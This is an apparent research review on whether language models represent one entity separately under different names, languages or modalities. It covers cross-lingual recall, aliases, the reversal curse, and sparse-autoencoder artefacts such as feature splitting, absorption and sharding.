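| OLMo 2 13B | 0.39 | 0.55 | 12% |

Gemma 3 12B could almost always translate at least one of the names, but of the facts it recalled in at least one of two languages, it missed about a fifth in the other. If it can translate "Londres" as "London" and still answers differently depending on which name is used, it resembles someone who knows both names but doesn't combine what they know under each. The last column is a lenient measure, though, because it requires only one successful translation out of four. That translation may be of "Paris" rather than "France", so the measure could hide some failures to connect a subject's two names.

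Adding the English name is like telling Pierre that Londres is London. It closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect consistency in Gemma and about a third in Llama. It should have closed nearly all of the gap if a missing identification were the whole problem. Even these fractions may overstate the role of identification, because an English word in the prompt could also help a model use what it learned from English text in other ways.

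Where all four translations failed, the models rarely recalled the fact in both languages. A model is most like Pierre on these facts, but many of the failures probably reflect a simple lack of knowledge. OLMo, which was trained mainly on English, had by far the most failures of this kind. A model that has hardly ever seen a name in Hebrew has no settled associations with it that could contradict what it learned in English, unlike Pierre, who has settled opinions about the city under both names.

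In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text from which they had removed evidence about 500 chosen facts. Any of these facts that the model then recalled in Persian should have come from English. They tested recall by having the model choose between the right answer and four wrong ones, which were either random or deliberately plausible. If the question is where an Iranian poet was born and the wrong answers are random, the right answer may be the only Iranian city on the list, so a model could pick it without having learned where the poet was born. Using Iranian cities for all five answers prevents this.

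Most facts the model had learned in English did not transfer to Persian when the alternative answers were tempting and every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject had been removed. Facts about subjects that appeared often in the English data transferred better. Subjects connected with Iran were much rarer in that data, and results for them were close to chance overall, although facts about the most frequent ones transferred moderately well.

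This condition is too strict to reveal a Frege case. If the Persian data never mention Albert Einstein, the model has had little chance to learn whom the Persian spelling names, so it is more like the person who knows no German than like Pierre. Oji and colleagues also trained a model on Persian text in which they replaced the removed sentences with neutral ones containing the name, so the name was familiar but came with none of the facts. This is a closer analogue, because the thinker in a Frege case has to be acquainted with the thing in both ways.

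Larger models also fail to use knowledge they have. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. They used ECLeKTic, a set of questions about subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of the languages tested, and CLIKE, a set that covers general facts. They compared the models' direct answers with answers given after reasoning in various languages.

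| Language of the reasoning | Gain on ECLeKTic | Gain on CLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the question | 6 points | 7 points |
| English | 9 points | 12 points |
| Chosen by the model, after considering where the fact comes from | 15 points | 16 points |

Reasoning in the language of the question helps a little, but switching to another language helps more, and English is not always best. When a question in English is about a little-known Japanese subject, a model may recall the fact more easily by reasoning in Japanese. The models improved without new information, so the facts must already have been in their weights.

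A model that switches to Japanese and carries on with the same subject has connected the two names. Pierre could not do this, because if he switched to French while thinking about London, he would have no reason to think about Londres. But the model doesn't make the connection on its own when it answers directly. Step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect in some of the vision-language models that recognised a picture but failed to recall facts about its subject.

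### Where recall fails

A model whose middle layers share features across languages can fail at three points. The name may not activate the shared feature, the model may fail to retrieve the fact, or it may retrieve the fact but fail to express it in the language of the question. Only the first failure resembles Pierre's situation.

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for where Llama-3.2-3B fails when recalling facts, using 2,862 facts in six languages with prompts such as "The main religion in Thailand is". They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to show which word the model would predict if it stopped there. When the model answered a Japanese prompt correctly, the English answer usually rose first and ranked highest at around layer 21. The Japanese answer overtook it only in the last layers.

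The model answered just 21.3% of the prompts correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer had formed in the middle layers but the model still produced the wrong word. Vocabulary gaps don't fully explain these output failures, since the model correctly translated 56.1% of the expected answers from English when asked directly. Harrasse and colleagues found a related weakness in their own models. When they trained the models further on Arabic, Chinese or German, the features that changed most were in the late layers and came to promote words of that language more strongly. A model that retrieves the fact that Thailand is mainly Buddhist but fails to produce the Korean word for it is not in a Frege case about Thailand, because the failure is in naming the answer rather than in identifying the country.

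In the other 78.3% of errors, the English answer never ranked first. These errors can include failures on entry as well as in the middle, since the English answer would also be missing if a name never activated its shared feature. Some evidence points to the middle. At layer 16, a word for the relation in question, such as "religion", was the top prediction at the end of the prompt in 43.3% of cases in English and 32.7% in other languages. A model that fails to represent "religion" may still have identified Thailand correctly.

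There is also evidence of trouble in the early layers. Harrasse and colleagues found that their models' tokenizer often splits Arabic words into small fragments, so the layers up to layer 3 are taken up with reassembling them. Early layers seem to retrieve facts about the named entity in English. If they also do so in Arabic, a name that takes three layers to assemble may be ready too late for that retrieval, much as pictures are in the LLaVA models. The gains from adding an English name are consistent with this, because the English name needs less assembly.

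An experiment like the one on LLaVA could help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could record a model's early activations on "Thailand" in an English prompt and copy them to the position of the Japanese name in the run on the Japanese prompt. This should correct the answer if the Japanese name did not activate the shared feature, but not if the model failed to process the relation.

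## What happens when one entity has several names or descriptions?

The French DJ David Guetta also releases music as Jack Back. The language model Pythia-12B gave Guetta's occupation as "DJ" but Jack Back's as "actor". The two questions differed only in the name, and both names belong to the same language, as Hesperus and Phosphorus do. But "actor" could be a guess about an unfamiliar name, in which case the model has only one representation of Guetta.

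### Changing only the name

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) took this example from RedirectQA, a dataset they built from Wikipedia redirects. For instance, a redirect sends a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article "The New York Times". RedirectQA combines 14,672 facts, such as a person's birthplace, with article titles and redirect names to make 30,560 pairs of a name and a fact. The researchers tested 13 models on these pairs.

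An earlier pilot used a different set of questions and compared Pythia-12B's answers when the entity was called by its article title and by a redirect name. In 23.7% of the 14,489 pairs, one answer was right and the other wrong.

| | Right under the article title | Wrong under the article title |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the redirect name | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong under the redirect name | 2,821 | 6,775 |

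The 23.7% makes Pythia look more consistent than it is, because the model got nearly half the pairs wrong under both names. Liu and colleagues' measure for languages leaves such pairs out, and it puts Pythia's consistency at 4,285 / (4,285 + 608 + 2,821), or about 0.56. Among the pairs Pythia got right under at least one name, it got 44% wrong under the other.

In the main experiment, all 13 models, including GPT-4o-mini, were sometimes inconsistent. They handled spelling variants best, such as "J M Coetzee" for "J. M. Coetzee". Common errors, such as "Christian Ronaldo", were harder, and alternative names and abbreviations were hardest, especially initialisms like "NYT". Longer versions of a name were easier, perhaps because they contain more clues.

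The article title isn't always the name that gets the correct answer. Pythia-12B said that José García Castro played baseball, but it correctly answered soccer when he was called Pepillo II.

Some of the alternative names, including 977 surnames and 395 given names, are poor tests of co-reference. Nishida and colleagues removed names that exactly matched the label of another entity, but a surname on its own usually fits many people. If a model answers differently for a full name and a surname alone, it may have associated the surname with a different person.

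The researchers also asked whether models store facts separately for each name. They counted how often each name appeared in the training data, and how often the entity appeared under any name. Only a name's own frequency should predict accuracy if the facts are stored fully separately, but the total should matter more if they are all stored under the entity. The table gives partial correlations, which measure how closely each frequency tracks accuracy after removing the effect of the other.

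| Model | Names in the questions | Entity's frequency | Name's own frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | Article titles | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B | Redirect names | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Article titles | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Redirect names | 0.065 | 0.114 |

For redirect names, both frequencies matter, so Nishida and colleagues concluded that a model's knowledge is partly shared between an entity's names. The effects are small, since a correlation of 0.146 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. The redirect names also include spelling variants. Text containing "J. M. Coetzee" could help a model with "J M Coetzee" because the two share most of their tokens, but that would be little evidence about whether text containing "David Guetta" helps it with "Jack Back".

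### From a name to stored facts

Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J use both to complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by".

The process begins at the last token of the name, the only token in the name that can attend to all of it. MLPs in the early layers add information about the thing named to this token. Information about the relation, here ownership, then moves to the end of the sentence. Finally, attention heads in later layers extract the matching fact from the name's last token, and the model outputs "Apple". Blocking attention in the middle and upper layers from the end of the sentence to the name reduced the probability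 of the right answer by up to 60%.

To see what the early layers add, Geva and colleagues converted the activations at the name's last token into a ranking of words. In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For the average of the name's token vectors before the first layer, the share was only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. The top words for "Iron Man" in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "armor", "Tony" and "Stark", so one name can bring up another name for the same character. But the list also includes words like "Marvel" that aren't names for Iron Man, so the presence of "Stark" shows that the model associates the two names, not necessarily that it identifies them as the same character.

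Two names for the same entity start as different tokens. If the early layers map "David Guetta" and his alias "Jack Back" to the same direction before the MLPs add any facts, the model can use everything it learned under one name when it is given the other. Otherwise, it retrieves facts separately for each name, and its answers agree only where it has learned the same fact under both.

The names could also converge later, if the model retrieves "David Guetta" as one more fact about Jack Back. By then, the signal may have passed the layers that could look up facts about Guetta, much as pictures reach those layers too late in the LLaVA models. Some evidence for this kind of delay comes from questions that involve an unstated intermediate entity. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Biran and colleagues, which found that copying a later layer's activations back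 into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of wrong answers to such questions.

### Comparing the states for two names

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) directly compares the internal states for different names. The researchers ran five models on about 160,000 sentences in which each name's referent was known, and recorded the activations at the name's last token. In these models, activations depend only on the text so far, so the researchers entered each sentence twice and used the second occurrence of the name, which comes after a full copy of the sentence.

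They then reduced each state to 20 numbers and measured how well the states for one entity clustered apart from those for other entities, with a score of 1 meaning complete separation. Across entities whose names ranged from similar to very different, the score for Llama-2 7B rose from 0.3 before the first layer to 0.81 at layer 8, then fell in later layers. This fits Geva and colleagues' account, in which the early layers determine what a name refers to.

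Very different names were harder. For the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, the score was only 0.5. Answers were also less consistent when an organisation's names were dissimilar. The researchers gave Llama-2 7B prompts such as "[name] was founded in" for 20 organisations with similar names and 20 with dissimilar ones. On average, the most common answer for an organisation made up 71% of the answers when its names were similar and 39% when they were dissimilar. Dissimilar names may also be rarer, which could explain part of the difference.

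The grouping may be partly due to the sentences around the names. If "Taugrés" appears in a report of a basketball game, the surrounding words help identify the team, whereas a RedirectQA question gives almost no context. The method for reducing the states also finds the combinations of activations that best separate the labelled entities, and the model may not use those combinations.

Sakata and colleagues tested one way a model might use its internal state for a name. They copied the state into the question "Does X refer to A or B?", and Llama-2 13B chose the right entity about 74% of the time when the state came from an early layer. But telling San Diego from San Francisco is easier than recognising two names for one city, because the state may still carry the spelling of the right answer.

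No study seems to have compared SAE latents for pairs of aliases in this way. An experiment could start with pairs of names from RedirectQA for which a model answers correctly under only one name. Researchers would put each name into the same short sentence and list the latents active on the name's last token at each layer. A latent active on "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" but not on the names of other DJs would be a candidate for a shared feature.

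Researchers could then copy the state for "David Guetta" into the position of "Jack Back" at each layer, as in the test suggested for "Thailand" and its Japanese name. They should ask the model about something like Guetta's birthplace rather than his occupation, since the state for almost any DJ would produce the answer "DJ".

Another check would use the Entity Lens, a method for turning hidden states back into multi-token names (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025, *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*). If the lens turned the state for "Jack Back" into "David Guetta", the model would have connected the two names. If it returned "Jack Back", that would show little, because the method also works for names the model never saw in training.

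### Names and descriptions

Frege's theory covers descriptions as well as names. "Tom Cruise's mother" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" have the same referent but present her differently. The pair is the best-known example of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33%.

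The celebrity questions are not a clean test for Frege cases, because the answer to "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" is Pfeiffer and the answer to the reverse question, "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", is Cruise. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "A is B" is shorthand for many relations besides identity, and that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid reverse. A better test would be to ask where Tom Cruise's mother was born and where Mary Lee Pfeiffer was born.

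Berglund and colleagues came closer by training GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", in which the name and the description refer to the same person. When given the description, the model could supply the name 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, but almost never if the name had come first. In the second case, the right name was no more probable than a random one. Yet models could reverse such a statement when it appeared in the prompt.

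So the model had learned an informative identity statement but could use it only from left to right. Suppose that the toy network has a one-way link, so that H copies its activation to P but P doesn't copy to H. "Hesperus" now produces H = 1 and P = 1, so the network answers yes about both dusk and dawn, as it did with the two-way link. "Phosphorus" still produces only P = 1, so the network wrongly answers that Phosphorus is not visible at dusk. But it still answers yes to "Is Hesperus Phosphorus?", because the original identity rule gives (1 × 0) + (1 × 1) − 0.5 = 0.5.

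Later work suggests that word order matters more than logic. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models from scratch on invented families. After reading that A is the father of B, the models could answer "Who is the son of A?" with more than 95% accuracy under the best training conditions. They did much worse when given B and asked for A. They had learned how "father" and "son" are related, but had trouble retrieving a fact in the reverse of the order in which they had read it.

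Newer models still have trouble with reverse questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but no worse when they could choose the answer to each from a list. They evidently had some connection in the reverse direction, but it was often too weak for them to produce the name without a list.

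Training can strengthen the connection without using any reversed facts. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) supplemented the training data of a billion-parameter model with statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which are as trivial as "Hesperus is Hesperus". The model's accuracy on reverse questions rose from near zero to 50%.

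The effect comes from how training sets the model's weights. Take a very simple model with one pair, A and B, and one weight from each input to each output:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Output A | 1 | *x* |
| Output B | 1 | 1 |

The fact "A is B" requires the weight from A to B, and the trivial statements require the weights from A to A and from B to B. No training sentence concerns *x*, the weight from B to A. Ma and colleagues show that, in a one-layer model, training favours weights with a small nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's overall size. For this table, the norm is

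√(3 + *x*² + 2|1 − *x*|)

The norm is about 2.24 when *x* = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when *x* = 1, so training creates the reverse connection. Without the trivial statements, the weights from A to A and from B to B could be zero, and the norm would then be smallest when *x* = 0.

A model that can recall a fact in both directions may still have no single representation of it. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods in which models fill in hidden words. One such method raised Gemma-3 4B's accuracy on reversed facts about invented celebrities from near zero to 45%. But the model's state for a reversed fact remained far from its state for the original, and a simple classifier couldn't distinguish the step between them from the step to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably stores the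 two directions as separate entries. However, some distance is expected because the model is about to produce different words in each state, and the classifier could have missed a more complicated connection.

Models seem to connect descriptions to the matching names, at least partly. Cárdenas Piepereit gave three small models descriptions of 200 everyday objects without naming them. In all three models, the state after a description was closer to the state for the right name than to those for comparable names. Copying the activations for the whole description into another prompt also made the right name more likely. Other tests gave weaker results, and one method of reading out the name stayed near chance. The study covers only common nouns, so it doesn't show whether "Tom Cruise's mother" activates a feature for one particular woman.

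A model can also fail to represent other people's Frege cases. Someone may want to meet their neighbour Yuri Gagarin without wanting to meet the first person in space, if they don't know the two are the same person. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether GPT-2 and BERT distinguish such sentences from ones where swapping the name for the description makes no difference. Classifiers trained on the models' activations did little better than chance. These models are old, and the result concerns how they represent reports of what people want or believe, not whether the models themselves connect the name with the description.

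### Why a second name can fail

When a model answers correctly about David Guetta but wrongly about Jack Back, it may never have learned that the names refer to the same person, or it may have learned this but not use it when answering. Or "Jack Back" may be too rare in the training data for the model to retrieve any facts from that name.

| Explanation | Does it answer other questions about Jack Back sensibly? | Does it accept that Jack Back is David Guetta? | Frege case? |
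|---|---|---|---|
| It never learned that the names co-refer | Yes | No | Yes |
| It learned this but does not use it | Perhaps | Yes | Only in part |
| The name is too rare | No | No | No |

A model that never learned that two names have the same referent is in a Frege case only if it has a working representation under each name. If one name is too rare for the model to have formed that representation, the model is like the person who knows no German. If the model has learned that the names co-refer but doesn't always use this fact, it treats them as co-referring in some computations and not in others, like the toy network with a one-way link. Telling the model that Jack Back is David Guetta would probably help in all three cases, so an improvement wouldn't show which case it was.

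Many of the failures in RedirectQA probably occur because the names are rare. For the frequency analysis of the Pythia models, Nishida and colleagues could use only 4,284 of the 30,560 pairs of a name and a fact. For the rest, their software found no mention of the entity in the training data, or none under that name. It may have missed some mentions, but many of the names must be uncommon. The answer "actor" also fits this explanation, since a model might give it if it had learned only that Jack Back sounds like a person.

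Nishida and colleagues also asked Pythia-12B directly about pairs of names, with questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It answered yes for only 33.4% of the true pairs and no for 71.1% of the false ones, an average of 52.2%, which is barely above chance. This could mean that the model hadn't learned which names co-refer, or that it was bad at yes-or-no questions. Its factual answers were most consistent across spelling variants, yet it answered yes for only 30.5% of the true pairs of that type. A model can evidently treat two names alike without being able to answer correctly when asked whether they refer to the same thing.

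For the largest models, a more plausible explanation is that they fail to use what they have learned. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if a model can supply it when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly. The questions varied in wording and direction but not in the name of the subject, so these results support the explanation for aliases only by analogy. Reasoning similarly helped when models had learned a fact in another language.

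The most promising candidate for a full Frege case is a person with a substantial record under each of two names. Charles Dodgson taught mathematics at Oxford and wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* as Lewis Carroll. A model in a Frege case would answer questions about Carroll's books and Dodgson's mathematics well, but deny that Dodgson wrote *Alice*. The training data of large models almost certainly includes the fact that the two are the same man. Researchers could instead train a model on text with every statement connecting the names removed, much as Oji and colleagues removed chosen facts from Persian text. The model would then have ample knowledge under both names, so the rarity of either name could not explain a failure to combine that knowledge.

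## Are the separate features in the model, or made by the method that finds them?

A Frege case requires two features in the model itself, but much of the evidence about image and text features comes from SAE latents. SAEs are trained to keep few latents active, so an SAE sometimes achieves the lowest training loss by using two latents for something the model represents with one direction. An SAE can also miss a distinction that the model makes.

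### How one feature becomes two latents

In feature splitting, a larger SAE has several latents where a smaller one had one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount a 2023 example involving base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A single base64 latent became three in a larger SAE, including one for letters and one for digits.

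The narrower latents may reflect real distinctions in the model, but pressure for fewer active latents can also produce them. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square would activate two. A larger SAE for the same network could have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one.

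The same could happen with Venus. Suppose a model represents Venus, evening and morning with three perpendicular unit vectors, *v*, *e* and *m*. Texts about Venus in the evening produce *v* + *e*, and texts about Venus in the morning produce *v* + *m*. An SAE with one latent for each vector needs two active latents for either text, each with strength 1, so the total size of *z* is 2. An SAE with one latent along *v* + *e* and another along *v* + *m* needs only one active latent, with strength √2 (about 1.41). Both SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly, but the second incurs a smaller penalty. It has two Venus latents that activate on different texts, although the model has only one Venus feature. It would need more combined latents for Mars in the evening, Mars in the morning and so on, so larger dictionaries have more room for this.

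Feature absorption is harder to spot. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an example in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One SAE latent activates on words that begin with S, but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" activates instead, and its direction includes a little of the "starts with S" direction. It activates about five times as strongly as the main latent would, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the word's first letter, but removing only the part without the "starts with S" component had no significant effect. The model seems to use one "starts with S" direction for all these words, and the SAE seems to have divided it between two latents.

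Absorption happens because "short" always begins with S. Whenever the model represents the word, it also represents the letter, so an SAE can use one fewer active latent by storing both in one direction. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, it absorbed the general feature into the specific one. They prove that absorption lowers the SAE's loss in this situation. Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds that other groups had released, and was more common in larger and sparser SAEs.

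Names are an obvious case where this could happen. If a model has one Venus feature and also represents the spelling "Phosphorus", an SAE may have a general Venus latent that doesn't activate on "Phosphorus" and a "Phosphorus" latent whose direction includes Venus. Someone looking only at which latents activate would conclude that the model has two features for the planet.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the closest imitation of a Frege case, which it calls feature sharding. Sharded latents have similar columns of *D*, so they contribute nearly the same direction, but different rows of *W*, so they activate on different inputs. In an SAE trained on Pythia-160M, one latent activates on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". At least one of them was active at 366 positions in the text, but both at only seven. Their directions had a cosine of 0.74. Adding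 either direction to the model's activations where neither latent was active raised the model's score for the word "aim" by a similar amount (0.56 and 0.61). On this test, the latents are redundant because they have the same effect, even though they activate on different inputs.

Sharding is common enough to matter. Among pairs of latents with similar directions, an average of 21.5% activated at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one latent activated almost only where the other did, so the two were not fully separate routes. Researchers are most likely to examine the latents that account for the most activation, and those in the top quarter had about 1.6 times as many near-duplicates as the average latent.

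### Different seeds, different dictionaries

SAE training starts from random weights, and a different random seed can produce a different dictionary even with the same model and data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in another, and counted it as shared if its row of *W* and its column of *D* both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent's direction reappeared in the other 95. They used the same threshold but compared only the columns of *D*, which is a more lenient test.

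| Model and type of SAE | Latents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fixed number of active latents | 131,000 | 30% shared by two SAEs |
| Pythia-160M, fixed number of active latents | 32,768 | 42% shared by two SAEs |
| GPT-2, fixed number of active latents | 16,384 | 52% reappear in at least 95% of runs, 10% in at most 5% |
| GPT-2, penalty on the total size of *z* | 16,384 | 81% reappear in at least 95% of runs, 0.3% in at most 5% |

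The two GPT-2 rows show how much the result depends on the design of the SAE. The penalty makes the latents more repeatable, but the SAE's reconstruction then explains 83% of the variation in the activations instead of 89%. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap between SAEs with more latents. Even when they compared nine SAEs of Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared latents were easy to interpret, so being able to interpret a latent doesn't mean another run would find it.

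Gerasimov and colleagues give a stronger reason to distrust labels. They trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The latents could still score well on an automated test of their descriptions, but few reappeared across seeds.

Unstable latents still carry some information. As a group, they cover much the same region of activation space in every run, but the runs divide it differently, just as points on a map can be described equally well by their distances north and east or northeast and southeast. In an artificial dataset, Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 features in a two-dimensional plane. Any one latent for these features reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs, while latents for features outside the plane reappeared almost every time. If a model represented Venus in such a region, the information would be real, but the number of Venus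 latents would depend partly on the seed.

Features for particular names may be especially unstable. The unstable latents in GPT-2 were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and 39% of their descriptions mentioned a substring (a fragment of a word), compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing stable latents also changed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

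### No fixed list of features

Even a latent that reappears in every run may not be a basic unit. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents from an SAE of GPT-2, to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. The second SAE described each latent with four components on average. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into components for science, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words starting with a capital E. The breakdown is approximate, since the components explained about 55% of the variation in the latents' directions.

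Spelling matters for Frege cases because a latent that researchers label "Einstein" may combine facts about the man with facts about how his name is spelled, such as its capital E. A latent for his photograph would presumably lack the spelling, so the two directions would differ even if the model represented the man in the same way for both.

Leask and colleagues also added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half its size. They conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of basic features, and they are unsure whether such a list exists. If it doesn't, the number of features a model has for Einstein may be defined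 only relative to a choice of dictionary. One could still ask whether later computation can respond to one part of the representation and not the other, which is what the first condition requires.

Small dictionaries can cause the opposite error, merging two real features whose directions are close. Even a large dictionary can merge them if its training rewards image and text latents for being active together. Lee and colleagues work this out for a single concept whose image and text directions have a cosine of ρ. Under one such reward, the SAE keeps two latents if the weight on the reward is below

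2(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

and merges them if the weight is above it. With ρ = 0.489, the average they found in CLIP, the threshold is about 0.69. An SAE trained with a weight of 0.6 would report two latents and one trained with 0.8 would report one, although the model is the same.

### Changing the tool changes the modality split

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tested an SAE on CLIP that uses matching pursuit. A standard SAE scores all its latents at once. This one picks the latent that best fits the activations, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what remains. Standard SAEs gave the usual split between image latents and text latents, but the matching-pursuit SAE had many more latents that responded to both. The researchers suggest that the early steps account for what is specific to images or text, so what remains is more similar across the two.

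This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that image and text SAEs trained separately still give different directions for the same concept. But both can be right. Take the earlier example of an image direction and a text direction with a cosine of 0.489, here called *u* and *t*, and the direction *w* halfway between them. If *d* is the direction perpendicular to *w* that separates them, then

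*u* = 0.863*w* + 0.505*d*

*t* = 0.863*w* − 0.505*d*

One SAE could have a latent for *u* and another for *t*. A different SAE could have a shared latent for *w*, plus latents that add or subtract *d*. Both represent the same two vectors exactly, but only the second has a shared latent for the concept. We therefore can't conclude that the directions were the same all along because a matching-pursuit SAE finds *w*, or that they have nothing in common because another SAE finds *u* and *t*.

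Some further evidence suggests that the directions differ. Lee and colleagues compared one SAE trained on both images and text with a pair of separate SAEs that had the same total size. If images and text used identical directions, the pair should do worse, because each SAE would need its own copy of every concept. The pair did do worse on artificial data, but on real CLIP embeddings the errors were nearly equal, at 0.090 for the shared SAE and 0.089 for the pair. The shared SAE might have failed to find common directions that exist, but we would also expect this result if there were few to find.

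Separate training does not rule out combined latents, though. Photographs of surfboards usually show the sea, while captions may mention a surfer instead. An image SAE might learn a latent for surfboard plus sea, and a text SAE one for surfboard plus surfer. If each latent were an equal mix of a shared surfboard direction and an unrelated direction of its own, their cosine would be 0.5, the same as for the two Venus latents and very close to the 0.489 that Lee and colleagues measured. Comparing image SAEs with each other wouldn't reveal this, because they could all learn the same combination. A better check would be to compare photographs of a beach with and without a surfboard, do the same with captions, and see whether the two average differences point the same way.

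Structured SAEs change the split differently. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) grouped neighbouring parts of a picture into regions and trained an SAE to use each latent in few regions. They applied this method to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A language model then described what each latent responded to in images and in text, and judged whether the two descriptions were consistent.

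| Layer | Respond to both modalities: standard SAE | Respond to both modalities: structured SAE | Consistent among these: standard SAE | Consistent among these: structured SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% | 72.1% | 29.4% | 33.7% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 48.2% | 32.7% | 36.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% | 40.4% | 32.2% | 34.8% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 54.9% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

Liao and colleagues emphasise the rise in consistency, but the structured SAE also has fewer latents that respond to both modalities. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of latents that respond to both and do so consistently. This share rises slightly in layer 5, from 22.7% to 24.3%, but falls in layers 10, 15 (from 21.9% to 14.1%) and 20. So the structured SAE makes the multimodal latents more consistent without finding more concepts that images and text share.

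A latent that responds to both images and text isn't necessarily a shared feature. Most of the standard SAE's latents respond to both, unlike the latents in CLIP, but usually not to the same thing. Even the structured SAE has a latent that responds to pictures of pugs and to the word "umpire". A latent in layer 5 is a better candidate for a shared feature. It responds to mentions of Big Ben and to pictures of a tall, ornate clock tower, although any similar tower might activate it.

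### What would show that the separation is real

No single test rules out all these errors, but a real separation should pass most of the following.

- Both latents should reappear across seeds. This makes an accident of training unlikely, but not absorption, which lowers the loss and so could recur in every run.
- Both should reappear in dictionaries of several sizes. A pair found only in the largest dictionary may be the result of splitting. A pair missing from the smallest tells us little, because small dictionaries merge and omit features.
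- A method without a dictionary should agree. For example, researchers could train a simple classifier to recognise Charles Dodgson from sentences that use that name, and then apply it to sentences about Lewis Carroll. If it works there but not on sentences about other Victorian authors, the model probably represents something about the man in the same way under both names. Chanin and colleagues used a classifier of this kind to find words on which the "starts with S" latent was wrongly inactive.
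- Changing one feature should affect behaviour in ways that changing the other does not. Sharded latents fail this test. Passing it is the best evidence that the difference matters to the model and not only to the SAE.

The evidence for images, languages and aliases does very differently on these tests.

| Separation | Stable across seeds and sizes? | Found without a dictionary? | Separate effects? |
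|---|---|---|---|
| Images and text | Across seeds, for common concepts. Little evidence on sizes | Yes, for the components that process the input | Yes for whole circuits, but unclear for single concepts |
| Languages | Little evidence for single entities | Mostly no, since patching points to shared concepts in the middle layers | Mostly no, since features from English prompts also work in French and Chinese |
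| Names and aliases | No direct evidence from SAEs | Partly, since the states for very different names are less alike | Unclear, since rare names could explain the different answers |

The case for real separation is strongest for images and text, but it combines results from different models. Studies found the stable directions in CLIP and similar models, and the separate circuits in models that answer questions, such as Qwen2-7B-VL. The circuit experiments swapped large groups of components, not the features for a single jet or glacier.

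## What happens when only one of two co-referring features is changed?

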